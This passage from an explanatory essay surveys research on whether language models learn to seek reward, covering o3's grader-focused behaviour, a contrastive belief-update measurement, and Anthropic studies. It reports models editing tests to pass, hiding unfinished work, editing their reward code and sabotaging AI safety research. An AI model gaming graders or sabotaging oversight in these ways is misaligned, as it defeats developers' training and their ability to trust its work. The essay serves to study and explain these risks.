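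This is close to a test that separates pursuing the intended goal from pursuing the grader's approval. The result also differs from what the smiley-face story would suggest. An AI that had come to pursue smiles would keep pursuing them after learning that its grader now rewarded frowns. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so it was pursuing something more abstract than any particular surface feature.

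The study covers a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. Training on the documents could have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the effect grew between the early and late versions. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader.

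Reward-seeking may be harder to correct than the error in CoinRun. Moving the coin in a few levels penalises an agent that only runs to the right. But a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will do well at any task the developers add, so more varied training does not penalise it.

Even a clear result from Højmark and colleagues' measurement would not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of AIs whose goals would all make them do well in training. One might care only about the return from its next action, which could make it less likely to try to seize power. Redwood Research also gives the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips in the distant future, and so has reason to do well in training because that will help it to be used and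 gain influence later.

### Flawed rewards that do less damage

A flawed reward does not always produce a model that pursues the flaw. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's coding style followed the grader's supposed preference. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the training. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, so Kimi K2.5 showed little sign of trying to please its grader in general. But the documents describing the preference were about OpenAI's graders, and may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

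In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether smaller kinds of cheating lead to larger ones. They rewarded a language model for flattery and then for progressively worse behaviour, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, they gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials. Even a few such edits are worrying, since nobody had trained the model to make them, but a model that wanted reward above all and understood that it could edit the code should have done so far more often.

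The most direct evidence that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns comes from a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes. Models that learned to use the loopholes also behaved worse in unrelated tests, and sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told models during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, the models cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

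The reward and the cheating were essentially the same in both cases. The cases differed in whether cheating went against the instructions, which seems to have changed what the models learned about how to behave in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cautions that changing the instructions is only a partial remedy and can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. It also did nothing to stop the rewarded cheating itself.

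### Models that began with human text

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about a machine that would learn its goals mainly from reward. Today's language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and only then receive rewards. This makes them a poor test of that argument.

The formula that Shapira and colleagues use shows that reward training of this kind changes how often a model does things it already does sometimes. With a score difference of 0.5 and β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 148. A behaviour that occurred 20 per cent of the time then occurs 97 per cent of the time, but one that occurred once in a million times still occurs only about 150 times in a million. A language model may therefore never try a strange but highly rewarded action, so its behaviour tells us little about a machine that searches widely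 for reward. The formula describes an idealised method that keeps a model close to its starting point, and long reinforcement learning with a weaker restraint can move a model much further.

Pretraining gives language models concepts of graders, tests and AIs that cheat, as well as concepts such as helpfulness and flattery. Højmark and colleagues' method works only because language models can change their behaviour after reading documents. The CoinRun agent learned from scratch and had no concept of a grader, so it could not have acted on a belief about one. Both the good behaviour of language models and their reward-seeking may therefore owe a lot to what people have written.

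Chatbots also cannot rewire anyone's face, so that they have not done so is no evidence about what a more powerful system would do.

The evidence still helps predict how systems like these will behave, and it becomes more relevant to the original argument as developers use more reinforcement learning after pretraining. The o3 results provide an early comparison of four versions that had the same pretraining but different amounts of reward training. The versions with more reward training focused more on the grader.
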